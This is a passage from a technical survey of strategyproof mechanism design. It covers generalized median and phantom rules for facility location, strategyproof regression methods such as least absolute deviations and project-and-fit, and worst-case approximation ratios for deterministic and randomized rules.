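Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that monotonicity still holds. Suppose that reporting 4 led to 10 and reporting 6 led to 0. An agent at 4 would report 6, because 0 is closer to them than 10 is, and an agent at 6 would likewise report 4 to get 10. Whenever a higher report leads to a lower outcome, at least one of the two agents has a reason to lie.

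A jump, by contrast, can preserve strategyproofness if it occurs in the right place. Suppose the outcome jumps from a to b when the report passes d. An agent just below d gets a but could get b by reporting slightly higher, so a must be at least as close to d as b is. An agent just above d gets b but could get a by reporting slightly lower, so b must be at least as close to d as a is. The two distances are therefore equal, and d is the midpoint of a and b.

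The rule that returns 0 below ½ and otherwise returns the report jumps from 0 to ½, so it should switch at the midpoint, ¼. If it returns 0 up to ¼, ½ between ¼ and ½, and the report above ½, no agent with distance preferences can gain by lying. An agent at 0.4 now gets 0.5 by telling the truth.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that every strategyproof rule for distance preferences can be built from one of Moulin's rules by choosing a list of gaps that do not overlap and contain no phantoms. If the outcome of Moulin's rule falls inside a gap, the new rule picks the nearer end of the gap instead. The list of gaps may be countably infinite.

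When the outcome is exactly the midpoint of a gap, the designer may choose either end. The choice may depend on the reports, provided that raising reports never moves the outcome from the higher end to the lower one. Suppose the mechanism selects the lower of two agents' reports, with a gap from 0 to 10. If both report 5 and the tie goes to 10, it must also go to 10 when one reports 5 and the other 7. Otherwise the agent at 7 would get 0 and could get 10 by reporting 5. If the tie goes to 0 when both report 5, the designer may choose either end for reports of 5 and 7.

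Gaps in a rule's range are useful when some outcomes are impossible, such as sites where nobody may build or temperatures that a thermostat can't hold. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that for any closed set of outcomes, there is a strategyproof rule that produces exactly those outcomes.

Suppose a town can build a library only at 0 or 1, the two ends of a street. It builds at the end nearer the median of the residents' reported locations, or at 0 if the median is exactly ½. If five residents live at 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.45 and the library goes to 0. This amounts to a majority vote in which each resident votes for the closer site, so residents who care only about distance have no reason to lie.

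Suppose the resident at 0.45 prefers the library at 1, because the way to 0 is uphill. This preference is still single-peaked. If the resident reports 0.6, the median becomes 0.6 and the library goes to 1. The residents at 0.1 and 0.3 could do the same if they preferred 1, since each of them can change the majority. The town can prevent this by asking residents which site they prefer instead of where they live, but it can't infer the preferred site from their best points.

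Under distance preferences, every rule with a jump never produces some outcomes, so it can't respect unanimity. A rule that doesn't respect unanimity, such as the constant rule, has no finite approximation ratio. Research on accuracy therefore needs to consider only Moulin's rules if the facility can go anywhere on the line.

This reasoning requires a continuous line. When agents and facilities can occupy only separate points, distance preferences allow additional rules even if every point is a possible outcome. In an example from Filimonov and Meir, a junction has three neighbors, A, B and C, and a further point D lies beyond C. When an agent moves from C to D, the facility moves from B to A. A and B are equally far from the agent, so the agent has no reason to lie. An agent at C with other single-peaked preferences might prefer A, and could get it by reporting D.

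### The agent's cost never jumps

*Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2020) proves that when a truthful agent's location changes by some amount, their expected distance from the facility changes by at most that amount, even if the facility's location jumps. This holds for any strategyproof rule, including randomized ones, and in any number of dimensions.

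Suppose instead that the facility were on average 7 away from an agent at 3 and 5 away from an agent at 4, when each reports truthfully. The agent at 3 could report 4. The facility would then be on average 5 away from 4, and so at most 6 away from 3, which is better than 7. The same argument works for any two locations.

When the library goes to the nearer of 0 and 1, a resident's distance from it changes continuously with the resident's location, rising to ½ at the middle of the street and then falling. Under the rule that returns 0 for reports below ½ and the report itself otherwise, the distance drops from almost ½ to 0 at ½, so agents just below ½ gain by reporting ½.

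A lottery can also change abruptly while the expected distance does not. For example, a rule for one agent could put the facility at 5 if the report is between 0 and 10, and otherwise at 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent at 12 is 7 away from 5, and the lottery gives distances of 12 and 2, which also average 7. An agent at 8 is 3 away from 5 but would have an expected distance of 5 under the lottery. No agent can lower their expected distance by lying, even though the lottery changes abruptly when the report passes 10.

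Tang and colleagues use the bound to study rules in two or more dimensions with straight-line or similar distances. They show that a deterministic rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting.

### Phantom functions and grading curves

Moulin described anonymous rules with a median and all others with the min–max formula. Jennings and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version 2023) derive both from a *phantom function*, which gives the values a(S) of the min–max formula. These values are the outcomes when each agent reports either the bottom or the top of the scale. The only requirement is that moving an agent from the bottom to the top never lowers the outcome. Each such function corresponds to exactly one strategyproof rule.

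The paper shows that every strategyproof rule, anonymous or not, is then a median. The designer ranks the agents by their reports and looks up n + 1 values: the outcome if nobody reports the top, if only the highest reporter does, if the highest two do, and so on, with everyone else reporting the bottom. The result is the median of these values and the n reports.

In the club with a treasurer, for example, the budget is the median of three reports on a scale from 0 to 100, capped at 50 or the treasurer's figure, whichever is higher. If the treasurer wants 45 and the others want 70 and 80, the values are 0 for nobody, 0 for the member at 80 alone, 50 for the two ordinary members and 100 for all three. The median of 0, 0, 45, 50, 70, 80 and 100 is 50. If the treasurer wants 75 instead, the two highest reporters are the treasurer and the member at 80, and their value is 100 rather than 50. The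 median of 0, 0, 70, 75, 80, 100 and 100 is 75.

The phantoms now depend on the order of the reports, but the designer takes them from a list fixed in advance, so no agent gains by changing the order.

A related form avoids the ranking. For any level y, imagine that everyone who reports y or more moves to the top and everyone else to the bottom. The outcome is the highest y for which the phantom function then gives at least y. For anonymous rules only the share of agents at or above y matters, which leads to the *grading curve*, a function g that gives the share required at each level. The outcome is

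sup { y : the share of reports at or above y is at least g(y) },

where sup means the highest such level. A constant curve of one half gives the median, or the upper of the two middle reports if their number is even. The Iranian Consortium's procedure has the same form, with a constant 70 percent and with the companies' weights in place of a head count.

If the required share of residents rises in a straight line from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top, the phantoms are evenly spaced. On the road from 0 to 10, the stop can go to y only if at least a share y/10 of the residents report y or more. With residents at 0, 1 and 9, one third report more than 1, which is enough to move the stop up to 3⅓, so it goes there. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategyproof rule that is *proportional*, meaning, for example, that if all residents are at the two ends and a third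 of them are at the top, the stop goes a third of the way up.

The designer can use the same curve for three residents or three thousand, while a list of phantoms has to change with the number of agents. Keeping the curve fixed also makes the rule *consistent*, meaning that if two groups reach the same outcome separately, they also reach it together. The share of the combined group at or above any level lies between the shares of the two groups, so a level that passes in both groups, or fails in both, does the same in the combined group. Jennings and colleagues prove that the consistent anonymous rules are exactly those with a curve that doesn't depend on the number of agents.

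The forms also differ in how much computation they need. With 20 agents, the min–max formula requires comparing over a million groups. The median form needs 21 values of the phantom function, and the curve form needs about five because each step can halve the range of candidate levels.

Further conditions reduce the choice of phantoms. If the reports are grades, such as poor, fair and good, only their order has meaning, so the outcome shouldn't depend on the numbers assigned to them. Jennings and colleagues show that, apart from constant rules, the only anonymous strategyproof rules with this property choose the kth highest report for some fixed k. *Nearly Complete Characterization of 2-Agent Deterministic Strategyproof Mechanisms for Single Facility Location* (Lin, 2020) similarly shows that a strategyproof rule on a line that respects unanimity always puts the facility at one of the reported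 locations if moving all the reports by the same amount also moves the outcome by that amount. Evenly spaced phantoms violate this condition, since the stop stays at 3⅓ when the residents at 0, 1 and 9 all move up the road by 1.

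## Least absolute deviations as a strategyproof regression, 2008 to 2018

A designer can use the flat-or-exact condition to test a regression rule, but not to find one. Least absolute deviations is a natural candidate because it returns the median when the formula is a constant. Dekel and colleagues proved that least absolute deviations remains group strategyproof when agents have different features, as long as the designer handles ties properly. They presented the work in 2008 and published it in full in 2010.

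The designer first fixes a class of allowed functions. The class must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. All linear formulas in the given features form such a class, and so do all linear formulas without negative coefficients. Once the reports are in, the rule has two steps:

1. Find the functions in the class with the smallest total absolute error, Σ|f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.
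2. If there are several, choose the one with the lowest score on a strictly convex criterion fixed in advance, such as the sum of the squared coefficients.

Strict convexity means that a mixture of two different functions has a lower score than the same mixture of their scores, so two functions can't tie for the lowest score. For linear functions, the first step is a linear program and the second is a quadratic program. Standard software solves both.

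### Four shops

Suppose a chain's head office fits a line to predict how many extra crates of stock each of its four shops needs, based on how many years the shop has been open. The shops have been open for 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, and their true needs are 4, 0, 0 and 4 crates. Each manager wants an accurate prediction for their own shop.

Least squares gives every shop 2 crates. If the manager of the newest shop reports 6 instead of 4, the line becomes 3.4 − 0.6x, where x is the number of years, and that shop gets 3.4. A report of about 6.86 would give it 4.

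Many lines tie under least absolute deviations, so the result depends on the second step. Any line that passes no higher than 4 at the oldest and newest shops and no lower than 0 at the two in between has a total error of 8, because moving from one such line to another adds as much error at some shops as it removes at others.

| Rule | Newest shop gets, if truthful | Newest shop gets, if it reports 6 |
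|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 3.4 |
| Least absolute deviations, ties broken by least squares | 2 | 3.4 |
| Least absolute deviations, ties broken by smallest coefficients | 0 | 0 |
| Least absolute deviations, ties broken by closeness to the constant 2 | 2 | 2 |

Breaking ties by least squares makes manipulation possible again, because the criterion then depends on the reports. The last rule in the table chooses the same line as least squares when everyone is truthful. It is strategyproof because the designer chose the number 2 before seeing any reports.

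Least squares is not strategyproof because its penalty gets steeper as a report gets further from the prediction, so an agent who exaggerates enough can outweigh everyone else. The prediction also changes continuously with the report, so the agent can avoid overshooting. Dekel and colleagues show that the same happens with every strictly convex penalty whose slope grows without limit. If the prediction misses an agent's true label, and some function in the class produces that label at the agent's features, the agent can bring the prediction closer by lying. Under absolute error, the slope is always 1, however extreme the report.

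Penalties that grow more slowly as the error increases can fail to be strategyproof too. If four agents have labels 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the rule picks the constant that minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors, it returns 2. If the agent at 6 reports 4 instead, the rule returns 4, which is closer to that agent's true label.

Adding a penalty on large coefficients doesn't make least squares strategyproof either. Hossain and Shah (2020) point out in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* that the commonly used rules, including ridge regression and the lasso, are manipulable.

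### Why some liar must lose

The proof compares the fit f when the members of a coalition report truthfully with the fit g when some of them lie. All other reports stay fixed, whether or not they are honest. The proof shows that if no liar ends up worse off, f and g must be the same function.

The proof first replaces each false report with g(xᵢ), the prediction that the liar receives. Each replacement lowers the total error of g by the full distance that the report moves, and it can't lower any other function's total by more. So g still has the smallest total. Any function that now ties with g also tied with it before, so the second step still selects g.

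For small α > 0, the mixture m = (1 − α)f + αg belongs to the class because the class is convex. Since no liar is worse off under g, each liar's prediction under g either equals the one under f or lies on the same side of it as the true label. If α is small enough, moving from f to m therefore brings the prediction closer to the true label and to the false report by the same amount. Everyone else's report is the same in both cases, so the move changes the total error equally whether it is computed from the true labels or the false ones.

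The step from f to m can't lower the total absolute error for the true labels, because f minimizes it. The step therefore can't lower the total for the false labels either. Total absolute error is convex, so if f had a higher total than g for the false labels, every step from f towards g would lower it. Since g minimizes the total for the false labels, f, g and m must all have the same total for them, which means that f and m also tie for the true labels.

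Only the tie-break remains. The rule chose f when m was also available, so f scores no higher than m. It chose g when f was also available, so g scores no higher than f. If f and g were different, strict convexity would make their mixture m score lower than f, which contradicts the first comparison. So f and g are the same.

Any lies that change the fit therefore leave at least one liar with a worse prediction. Dekel and colleagues wrote in the slides for their 2008 talk that "somebody must have lied and lost". The argument uses only whether each prediction is above or below the true value, so it holds for all single-peaked preferences.

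### Weights and regularizers

Chen and colleagues showed in 2018 that the same proof covers a larger family of rules, which minimize

Σ wᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + h(f).

The weights wᵢ are nonnegative and may depend on the public features. The *regularizer* h is any convex function of f, often used to keep coefficients small so that the formula doesn't fit the noise in the data. The proof still holds with both additions, because a weight multiplies the error by the same number whether the reported label is true or false, and the regularizer doesn't depend on the labels. If h is strictly convex, there are no ties to break.

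The weights must not depend on the reports, which rules out discarding outliers. Suppose a designer drops the report furthest from the median and returns the lower of the two that remain. With reports of 0, 4 and 10, the designer drops 10 and returns 0. If the agent at 10 reports 7 instead, the designer drops 0 and returns 4, which is closer to 10. Weights that depend only on features keep the rule strategyproof, and Huang and colleagues use them to make it more accurate.

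When the formula is a constant c, a regularizer can reproduce any set of phantoms. A phantom at a adds the term |c − a|, as a report of a would. With n reports and n + 1 finite phantoms, minimizing the sum gives the median of all 2n + 1 numbers, which is Moulin's rule. In the bus stop example, the residents are at 0, 1 and 9, and the phantoms at 4 and 6 contribute h(c) = |c − 4| + |c − 6|. The sites 1, 4 and 6 have totals of 17, 14 and 16, so the stop goes at 4, as before. The phantoms at the two ends of the road, 0 and 10, together add 10 to the total for every site, so h can leave them out. If the line has no ends, a phantom at plus infinity contributes −c and one at minus infinity contributes +c.

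The same method works with features. The designer can add fictitious agents with fixed features and labels, because the error at a fixed point is a convex function of f. In the shop example, a fictitious shop would pull the line towards its label without giving any manager a reason to lie.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression multiplies each absolute error by q if the report is above the prediction and by 1 − q if it is below, where q is a number between 0 and 1. Least absolute deviations is the case q = 0.5. When the formula is a constant, the fit is a quantile of the reports, such as the third lowest of ten, and choosing that quantile is one of Moulin's rules.

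Chen and colleagues concluded that quantile regression is not strategyproof when agents have different features, and left open what a strategyproof version would look like. Their evidence is an example with 20 agents, one feature and q = 0.4, in which an agent with feature 13.9 and label 7.4 supposedly gains by reporting a very large number such as 2,000.

The example does not work. With truthful reports, the best line for q = 0.4 passes through (23.0, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2) and predicts about 1.6 for this agent. The agent's label is already above that line, so raising the report doesn't change the fit.

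The conclusion also contradicts the theorem in the same paper. Write r for the report minus the prediction. The weighted error is then

½|r| + (q − ½)r,

which equals qr when r is positive and (1 − q)|r| when it is negative. Added up over all agents, the second term is (q − ½)Σyᵢ − (q − ½)Σf(xᵢ). The sum of the reports does not depend on the fit, so it has no effect on which function is best. The sum of the predictions is linear in f, and a linear function is convex, so this part is a permitted regularizer. Quantile regression is therefore group strategyproof for every q, provided that the designer breaks ties by a fixed strictly convex criterion.

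### Agents with several data points

The proof assumes that each agent cares about one prediction. Dekel and colleagues also consider agents who hold several labels, such as the people a search company pays to rate how well web pages answer queries. One rater may want the query "jaguar" to return pages about the car, while another may want pages about the animal. Each agent wants the fitted function to have a small average error on their own points.

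Least absolute deviations is then manipulable even if the formula is a constant. Suppose one agent has the labels 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1. Every constant from 0 to 1 has the same total error, and the tie-break by size selects 0, which gives the first agent an average error of 2/3. If that agent reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1 and their average error falls to 1/3. The misreported label still gets a worse prediction, with its error rising from 0 to 1, but the agent gains on the other two labels.

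Payments solve this problem, as they did for the club's average. If each agent pays the sum of the others' errors, the agent's own error plus the payment equals the total error, which the rule minimizes when the agent reports truthfully. This works for any measure of error, including squared error. Dekel and colleagues note that the payments have no upper limit and that there is no obvious way to ensure that agents are willing to take part.

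For the setting without payments, they propose a rule called *project-and-fit*. It first fits each agent's points separately and replaces the agent's labels with the fitted values. It then applies least absolute deviations to all the new labels together. In the example, the labels become 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0. The rule has already made the change that the first agent wanted to make, so that agent gains nothing by misreporting.

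Project-and-fit is strategyproof when the fitted function is a constant. An agent's average error is smallest at the median of their own labels and rises in both directions, so their preferences are single-peaked, and the rule takes a median of the peaks. Dekel and colleagues call the rule group strategyproof, but in the strong sense this requires each agent's median to be unique. An agent with labels 0 and 10 has the same average error for any constant between them, so they can misreport to help someone else without increasing their own error.

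The rule gives up some accuracy to be strategyproof, but its total absolute error here is at most three times the minimum. If the rule returns a, at least half of the new labels are at or below a. Each belongs to an agent whose own median is at or below a, so at least half of that agent's true labels are too. At least a quarter of all true labels are therefore at or below a, and by the same argument at least a quarter are at or above it. Suppose the best constant is higher than a by a distance d. Moving there would save at most d on each label above a, at most three quarters of the total, and add d on each of the others, at least a quarter. The ratio of the two total errors is therefore at most 3, since any error common to both constants only brings it closer to 1.

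No deterministic strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a ratio below 3. Dekel and colleagues consider two agents who each have 101 identical labels, the first all at one value and the second all at another. They show that if a rule has a finite ratio, the two values can be chosen so far apart that the rule returns practically one of them, say the first agent's. If 50 of the first agent's labels then change to the second agent's value, the first agent still prefers their old value, by 51 labels to 50, and could get it by reporting the old labels. A strategyproof rule must therefore stay close to that value, which leaves 151 labels badly fitted. The other value would leave only 51, and 151/51 is about 2.96. With more labels per agent, the ratio approaches 3.

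The designer can do better with a good guess about the best constant. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) add copies of the guess to the new labels before taking the median, and these copies act as phantoms at a single point. For a parameter γ between 0 and 2, the ratio is at most 1 + γ if the guess is right and at most 1 + 4/γ however wrong it is. With γ = 1, the designer adds one copy for every three labels, and the bounds are 2 and 5. With γ = 2, there are no copies, and the rule is project-and-fit. Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule offers a better trade-off.

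Agents can also lie about how many points they have. Suppose one agent has the single label 1 and another has the labels 0 and 0. Project-and-fit returns 0, but if the first agent submits the label three times, it returns 1. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (Yan and Chen, 2020) allows agents to repeat, hide and falsify points. It shows that an anonymous and Pareto efficient rule is strategyproof in this setting only if it takes the median of the agents' own medians and n − 1 phantoms, counting each agent's median once however many points the agent reports. Such a rule can fit the data poorly when agents really do have different numbers of points. For example, it can return 0 when two agents have one label each at 0 and a third has a thousand labels at 1.

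The designer must also know which points belong to the same agent. Yan and Chen show that otherwise only constant rules are strategyproof. The rule must be strategyproof even when every point belongs to a different agent, so it must be a generalized median of all the points. But one agent may hold nearly all the points, and can then gain by misreporting one point to match the rest.

These results assume that agents care only about the points they label. Raters presumably care about far more pages than they rate. Dekel and colleagues handle this by sampling each agent's points from those the agent cares about. If every function's average error on an agent's sample is within ε/2 of its average error over everything the agent cares about, the agent can't gain more than ε by lying. For function classes of limited complexity, a sample size proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² is enough to meet this condition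 for an agent with probability 1 − δ.

Project-and-fit also works for lines through the origin, f(x) = ax, with the same ratio of 3. The error |ax − y| equals |x| times |a − y/x|, so the best-fitting slope is a weighted median of the ratios y/x.

The mechanism is not strategyproof for lines with an intercept. Suppose one agent has the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each pair lies on a line, so the first step changes nothing, and the joint fit is x/4. The second agent's average error is 5/8. If the agent reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the fit becomes the constant 1 and their average error falls to 1/2.

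Dekel and colleagues conjecture that, for formulas with two or more coefficients and agents who each have at least three points, any strategyproof rule that can produce every formula in the class is a dictatorship. They suspect this because an agent's preferred value for one coefficient depends on the others, and Border and Jordan had shown that slight interactions of this kind can leave dictatorships as the only strategyproof rules. The conjecture appears to still be open.

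A dictatorship would be a poor substitute. Suppose one agent has two points with label 0, at features 0 and ε, and another has two points with label 1, at features 1 and 1 + ε. Either agent, as dictator, would choose a constant line that misses both of the other's labels by 1, for an average error of 1/2 over the four points. The line f(x) = x has an average error of only ε/2, so the dictator's error is 1/ε times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

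## One facility: the accuracy lost to honesty, studied since 2009

Dekel and colleagues showed that project-and-fit has at most three times the optimal error. In 2009, Procaccia and Tennenholtz turned this kind of comparison into a research program, asking how close to the optimum a strategyproof rule can get without payments in problems such as facility location. Computer scientists usually accept an approximate solution because the exact one takes too long to compute. In facility location the exact solution is easy to compute, and the designer approximates only because agents would lie to influence it.

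The accuracy lost depends on what the designer wants to minimize. Most of the literature uses the total distance or the largest distance, according to the survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021). *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) added the sum of squared distances, the usual measure in regression. The table gives the lowest worst-case ratios that strategyproof rules can reach on a line.

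| Cost | Optimal site | Best deterministic ratio | Best randomized ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Median | 1 | 1 |
| Largest distance | Midpoint of the outermost agents | 2 | 3/2 |
| Sum of squared distances | Mean | 2 | 3/2 |

The median minimizes total distance and is strategyproof, so requiring honesty loses no accuracy for that objective. The other two objectives have different optimal sites, and a different lottery achieves the approximation ratio of 3/2 for each.

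### The largest distance

A planner choosing a site for a fire station may care most about the resident who lives furthest from it. The best site is then the midpoint between the two outermost residents, and the largest distance to the station is half the gap between them. Residents can manipulate this rule by misreporting where they live. If residents live at 0, 1 and 9 on a road from 0 to 10, the midpoint is 4.5, and the resident at 9 can move it to 5 by reporting 10.

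Any rule that keeps the facility between the outermost agents has a ratio of at most 2, because no agent can then be further from the facility than the outermost agents are from each other. The median, the lowest report and a dictatorship all meet this condition.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a largest distance below twice the optimum. Suppose one agent is at 1 and all the others are at 0. If the facility is at or beyond either end, the largest distance is at least 1, twice the optimum. A rule with a ratio below 2 must therefore choose some point p strictly between 0 and 1. Now suppose the agent at 1 is at p instead. By the same reasoning, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and p. But the agent at p can report 1 and get the facility exactly at p, so the rule is not strategyproof.

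Procaccia and Tennenholtz lowered the ratio to 3/2 with a lottery called *left-right-middle*. It puts the facility at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost report with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. The largest distance is the whole range when the facility is at either end, and half the range, which is the optimum, when it is at the midpoint. The average is three quarters of the range, or 3/2 times the optimum.

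The lottery is *strategyproof in expectation*, meaning that no agent can lower their expected distance from the facility by misreporting. Suppose the leftmost agent reports a location δ further left. The midpoint moves towards them by δ/2, and the facility goes there half the time, which lowers their expected distance by at most δ/4. But a quarter of the time the facility goes to their reported location, δ away from them, which raises their expected distance by δ/4, so they gain nothing overall. If they report a location further right, the left end and the midpoint both move away from them or stay where they are. An agent in the middle can affect the outcome only by reporting a location beyond one of the ends, and again the gain cannot exceed the loss.

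To prove that no such lottery has a ratio below 3/2, Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, use an argument that is short when the agents are on a line. If the agents are at 0 and 2, the facility's distances from them always add up to at least 2, so its expected distance from one of them, say the agent at 2, is at least 1. If that agent moves to 4, the facility's expected distance from the point 2 must still be at least 1, because otherwise an agent at 2 would gain by reporting 4. With agents at 0 and 4, the optimal site is 2, which is 2 away from both agents. A facility that is t away from this site is 2 + t away from the further agent, so the expected largest distance is at least 3, which is 3/2 times the optimum.

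### The sum of squared distances

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. Moving the facility a distance d from the mean adds nd² to the sum, where n is the number of agents. The ratio of any rule is therefore 1 + d²/v, where v is the average squared distance of the agents from their mean.

This gives a simple bound. Suppose that the facility is at a distance d from the mean, and that a share q of the agents live at the facility or on the far side of it from the mean. These agents are all at least d from the mean. The others must balance them, so on average they are at least qd/(1 − q) from the mean on the other side. The average squared distance v is then at least

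qd² + (1 − q)(qd/(1 − q))² = d²q/(1 − q),

and the ratio is at most 1 + (1 − q)/q = 1/q.

At least half the agents are at the median or on the side of it away from the mean, so the median has a ratio of at most 2. Feldman and Wilf proved this differently, and also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. Their argument resembles the one for the largest distance, with half the agents at each end. When the agents who live at p switch one at a time to reporting the far end, no switch can bring the facility closer to p.

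*Random dictatorship* picks an agent uniformly at random and puts the facility at that agent's report. Its expected sum of squared distances is exactly twice the optimum for every set of reports. Picking agent i adds n times that agent's squared distance from the mean to the optimal sum, and the average of this increase over all n agents equals the optimal sum. For total distance, random dictatorship's worst-case ratio to the optimum is 2 − 2/n.

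Feldman and Wilf's rule chooses the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise a random agent's report, as in random dictatorship. The mean gives the optimal sum and a random report gives twice that in expectation, so the ratio is 3/2 for every set of reports.

An agent who misreports by δ moves the mean by δ/n. The rule uses the mean half the time, so the lie reduces the agent's expected distance to the facility by at most δ/(2n). The rule picks the agent's own report with probability 1/(2n), which puts the facility δ away from them and adds δ/(2n) to their expected distance. Suppose the resident at 1 reports 0. The mean moves from 3⅓ to 3, which reduces that resident's expected distance by 1/6. But with probability 1/6 the facility is at 0 instead of 1, which adds 1/6, so lying leaves the resident exactly as well off as telling the truth.

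For residents at 0, 1 and 9, the expected sum of squares is 73 under this lottery, 65 under the median, and 50 under the median with phantoms at 4 and 6. A deterministic rule can therefore do better on particular reports, and the lottery is better only in the worst case.

Feldman and Wilf also proved that no rule that is strategyproof in expectation has a ratio below 3/2. Suppose a rule had a ratio of 3/2 − ε, and half the agents are at 0 and half at 4. The optimal site is then 2, and the optimal sum of squared distances is 4n. If the facility is at a distance t from 2, the sum is n(4 + t²), so the expected value of t² is at most 2 − 4ε. The facility's distances from the points 1 and 3 add up to 2 if t is at most 1 and to 2t otherwise, so their total is always at most 2 + t²/2. The expected total is therefore at most 3 − 2ε, so the expected distance from one of the two points, say 3, is at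 most 1.5 − ε.

The rest of the proof shifts the agents along the line:

1. Move the agents at 4 to 3, one at a time. The expected distance from 3 stays at or below 1.5 − ε, because an agent at 3 could have reported 4. The expected distance from 0 is therefore at least 1.5 + ε.
2. Move the agents at 0 to −1. The expected distance from 0 stays at or above 1.5 + ε, because an agent at 0 could report −1.
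3. The agents are now at −1 and 3, which is the original arrangement one step to the left. The expected distances from the inner points, 0 and 2, add up to at most 3 − 2ε, so the expected distance from 2 is at most 1.5 − 3ε.

Each repetition lowers this last distance by 2ε, so enough repetitions would make it negative, which is impossible. The bound 2 + t²/2 is exact only for t = 0 and t = 2, so a lottery that reaches 3/2 here must choose either the mean or one of the agents' locations.

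### What the two lotteries have in common

Feldman and Wilf built a family of lotteries that contains both left-right-middle and the lottery for squared distances. The designer lists several deterministic rules and gives each a weight. With probability 1/2, the lottery draws one of these rules according to the weights and uses its outcome, and otherwise it uses the weighted average of all their outcomes. For left-right-middle, the rules are to choose the lowest report and to choose the highest, with equal weights. For squared distances, the rules are all n dictatorships.

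The construction requires that when a lie moves the outcome of a listed rule, the liar's distance from the outcome grows by the full length of the move. Feldman and Wilf call such rules *boomerang* mechanisms. Every generalized median on a line is one, because a truthful agent gets the nearest point of an interval and a lie can only move the outcome along that interval, directly away from the agent. The lie can bring the weighted average closer to the agent by at most the average length of the moves, and it increases the agent's expected distance in the draw by exactly that much.

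The family does not include every randomized rule that is strategyproof in expectation. Feldman and Wilf give an exception that chooses each of the two outermost reports with probability 1/(2n) and the midpoint of each pair of neighboring reports with probability 1/n. If an agent in the middle shifts their report slightly, one midpoint moves closer and another moves away by the same amount, so their expected distance stays the same. In 2026, Gomes and colleagues still listed a full description of the rules that are strategyproof in expectation as an open problem.

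These guarantees also assume that an agent's displeasure is proportional to distance. Suppose instead that it is the square of the distance, and that two agents live at 0 and 10. Under left-right-middle, the agent at 0 has an expected displeasure of 37.5 if it reports truthfully and 33.5 if it reports −4. The false report moves the midpoint from 5 to 3, which lowers the agent's expected displeasure by more than the chance of a facility at −4 raises it.

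A *universally strategyproof* rule avoids this problem. It picks at random among deterministic strategyproof rules, with probabilities fixed before agents report, so agents have no reason to lie even if they know the result of the draw. Random dictatorship is one example. But Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* that, for the largest distance, Procaccia and Tennenholtz ruled out universally strategyproof rules with a ratio below 2 by any fixed margin.

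The three costs in the table are all related to one family of costs. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, use the pth root of the sum of the distances raised to the power p. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in Rd*, report that the median's ratio for this cost is 2^(1 − 1/p). The ratio is 1 for total distance (p = 1) and rises towards 2 as p grows and the cost approaches the largest distance. For p = 2, the cost is the square root of the sum of squares, so the ratio is √2, the square root of the sum of squares' ratio of 2.

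### Estimating a mean from people who care about it

A ratio compares a rule with the optimum for one set of reports at a time. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) instead treats the reports as a random sample. For example, a building manager might survey some occupants about their ideal temperature to estimate the mean for everyone in the building. The respondents have single-peaked preferences over the estimate. The manager judges a strategyproof rule by its *mean squared error*, the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true mean.

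If the ideal temperatures follow a normal distribution, the median of a large sample has about 1.57 (π/2) times the mean squared error of the sample mean. The manager can make up for this by surveying about 57 percent more people.

The median is not always the best strategyproof estimator, even when the distribution is symmetric. With an even number of reports, the designer can choose to always use the lower middle report, always use the upper one, or add one phantom report at a finite point b and take the median. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for a symmetric distribution, adding the phantom never gives a higher mean squared error than using either middle report, wherever b is. The error is strictly lower if the distribution has a positive density everywhere.

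The proof requires no knowledge of the distribution beyond its symmetry. Suppose the true mean is at or above b. The rule with the phantom differs from the lower median only when the lower median is below b. It then returns a higher number that is still at most b, and so is closer to the true mean. For example, if the reports are 18 and 23, the true mean is 22 and the phantom is at 20, the lower median is 18 and the new rule returns 20. If the true mean is below b, the same argument shows that the rule is at least as close to it as the upper median. Because the distribution is symmetric, the lower and upper medians have the same mean squared error, so the rule is at least as good as both.

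More finite phantoms help only if the designer knows roughly where the mean is. If all n − 1 phantoms are at 0, the rule does better than the median when the true mean is 0 and worse when the mean is far from 0. When the mean is far from the phantoms, all the reports lie on one side of them, and the rule returns the kth lowest report for some k. Among such rules, the median has the lowest error for a symmetric distribution. If the distribution can be anywhere on the line, the median (or, for even samples, the median with one finite phantom) is therefore the best choice in the worst case.

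The designer often knows the range of possible answers. Caragiannis and colleagues scaled this range to run from 0 to 1 and allowed asymmetric distributions. The median can then be far from the population mean, however large the sample is. If just over half the population is at 0 and the rest at 1, the median is 0 and the mean is almost ½, so the squared error is almost ¼.

With evenly spaced phantoms, the worst-case squared error in large samples falls to 1/16. If the estimate is x, about a fraction x of the reports are at or above x. The true mean is lowest if all of these reports are x and the rest are 0, which gives x². It is highest if they are all 1 and the rest are x, which gives x + x(1 − x). In both cases the mean differs from the estimate by x(1 − x), which is at most ¼.

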